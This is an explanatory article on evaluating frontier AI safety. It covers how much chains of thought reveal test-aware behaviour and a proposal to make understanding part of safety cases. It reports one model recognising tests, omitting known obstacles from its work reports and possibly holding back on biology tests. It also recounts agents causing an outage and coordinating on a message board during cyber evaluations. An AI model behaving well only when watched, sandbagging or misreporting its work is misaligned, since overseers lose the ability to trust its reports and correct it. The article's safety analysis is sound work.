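A test score can't show whether a model always keeps to its restrictions or does so only when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model behaves well only in tests. If 30 per cent of such a model's chains of thought would reveal this, the chance that none of 10 would reveal it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A developer who reads 10 and finds nothing can lower its estimate from 20 per cent to below 1 per cent, assuming that a model that always behaves well would never write that it doesn't.

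Now suppose the model would admit it in only 5 per cent of its chains of thought. The chance of finding no admission in 10 chains is then about 60 per cent, and the estimate falls only to 13 per cent. The developer has less evidence that the good behaviour will continue outside the test, even though the test scores are the same in both cases and the model is no more likely to misbehave.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, so a user who relies on those reports may not learn what went wrong.

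Low scores are also ambiguous. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did hardly better than its predecessor, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the gap. Readable reasoning might help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that can but holds back. The two cases call for opposite decisions about how tightly to restrict the model.

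For now, thezvi thinks monitors that see both actions and reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But he expects the reasoning to lose most of its value for this unless OpenAI changes course.

### Understanding as part of a safety decision

Somebody still has to decide whether to run or release such a model. One tool for this is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good one used to show that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this can no longer be assumed, because companies are in a hurry and AI can write a coherent document that nobody involved has understood.

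One proposal would require decision-makers to show that they understand four things: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why they framed the decision as they did. They would not have to follow the model's internal computation.

The evidence goes into two documents. The first, an Understanding Basis, covers whether the safety argument is consistent, rests on facts and agrees with outside knowledge. It also lists "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the decision. In the second, a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker has to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. She also records what she doesn't understand and whether that matters.

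The July attack shows how this could be useful. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after agents had already caused an outage. The simplification that agents work in isolation from one another might have been good enough for comparing test scores, but not for deciding whether the evaluations were safe to run. Some staff had seen agents use a message board in May and June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't recognise its significance. If one of those leaders had been asked to predict what thousands of agents would do with impossible tasks, the answer might have revealed the gap in their understanding.

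A requirement to record what nobody understands would also affect how a company treats a model like Astra. If the company's safety case relies on staff noticing bad intentions in the chain of thought, it would have to say how often staff can read it and what protects people when staff can't. The company might then give the model less access. Barrett and colleagues note that knowing we can't understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful.

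Their evidence that the method works is limited. They applied it to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, and to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In these trials, gaps in understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They designed the tests for decision-makers but haven't tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether a manager who passed would make better decisions.
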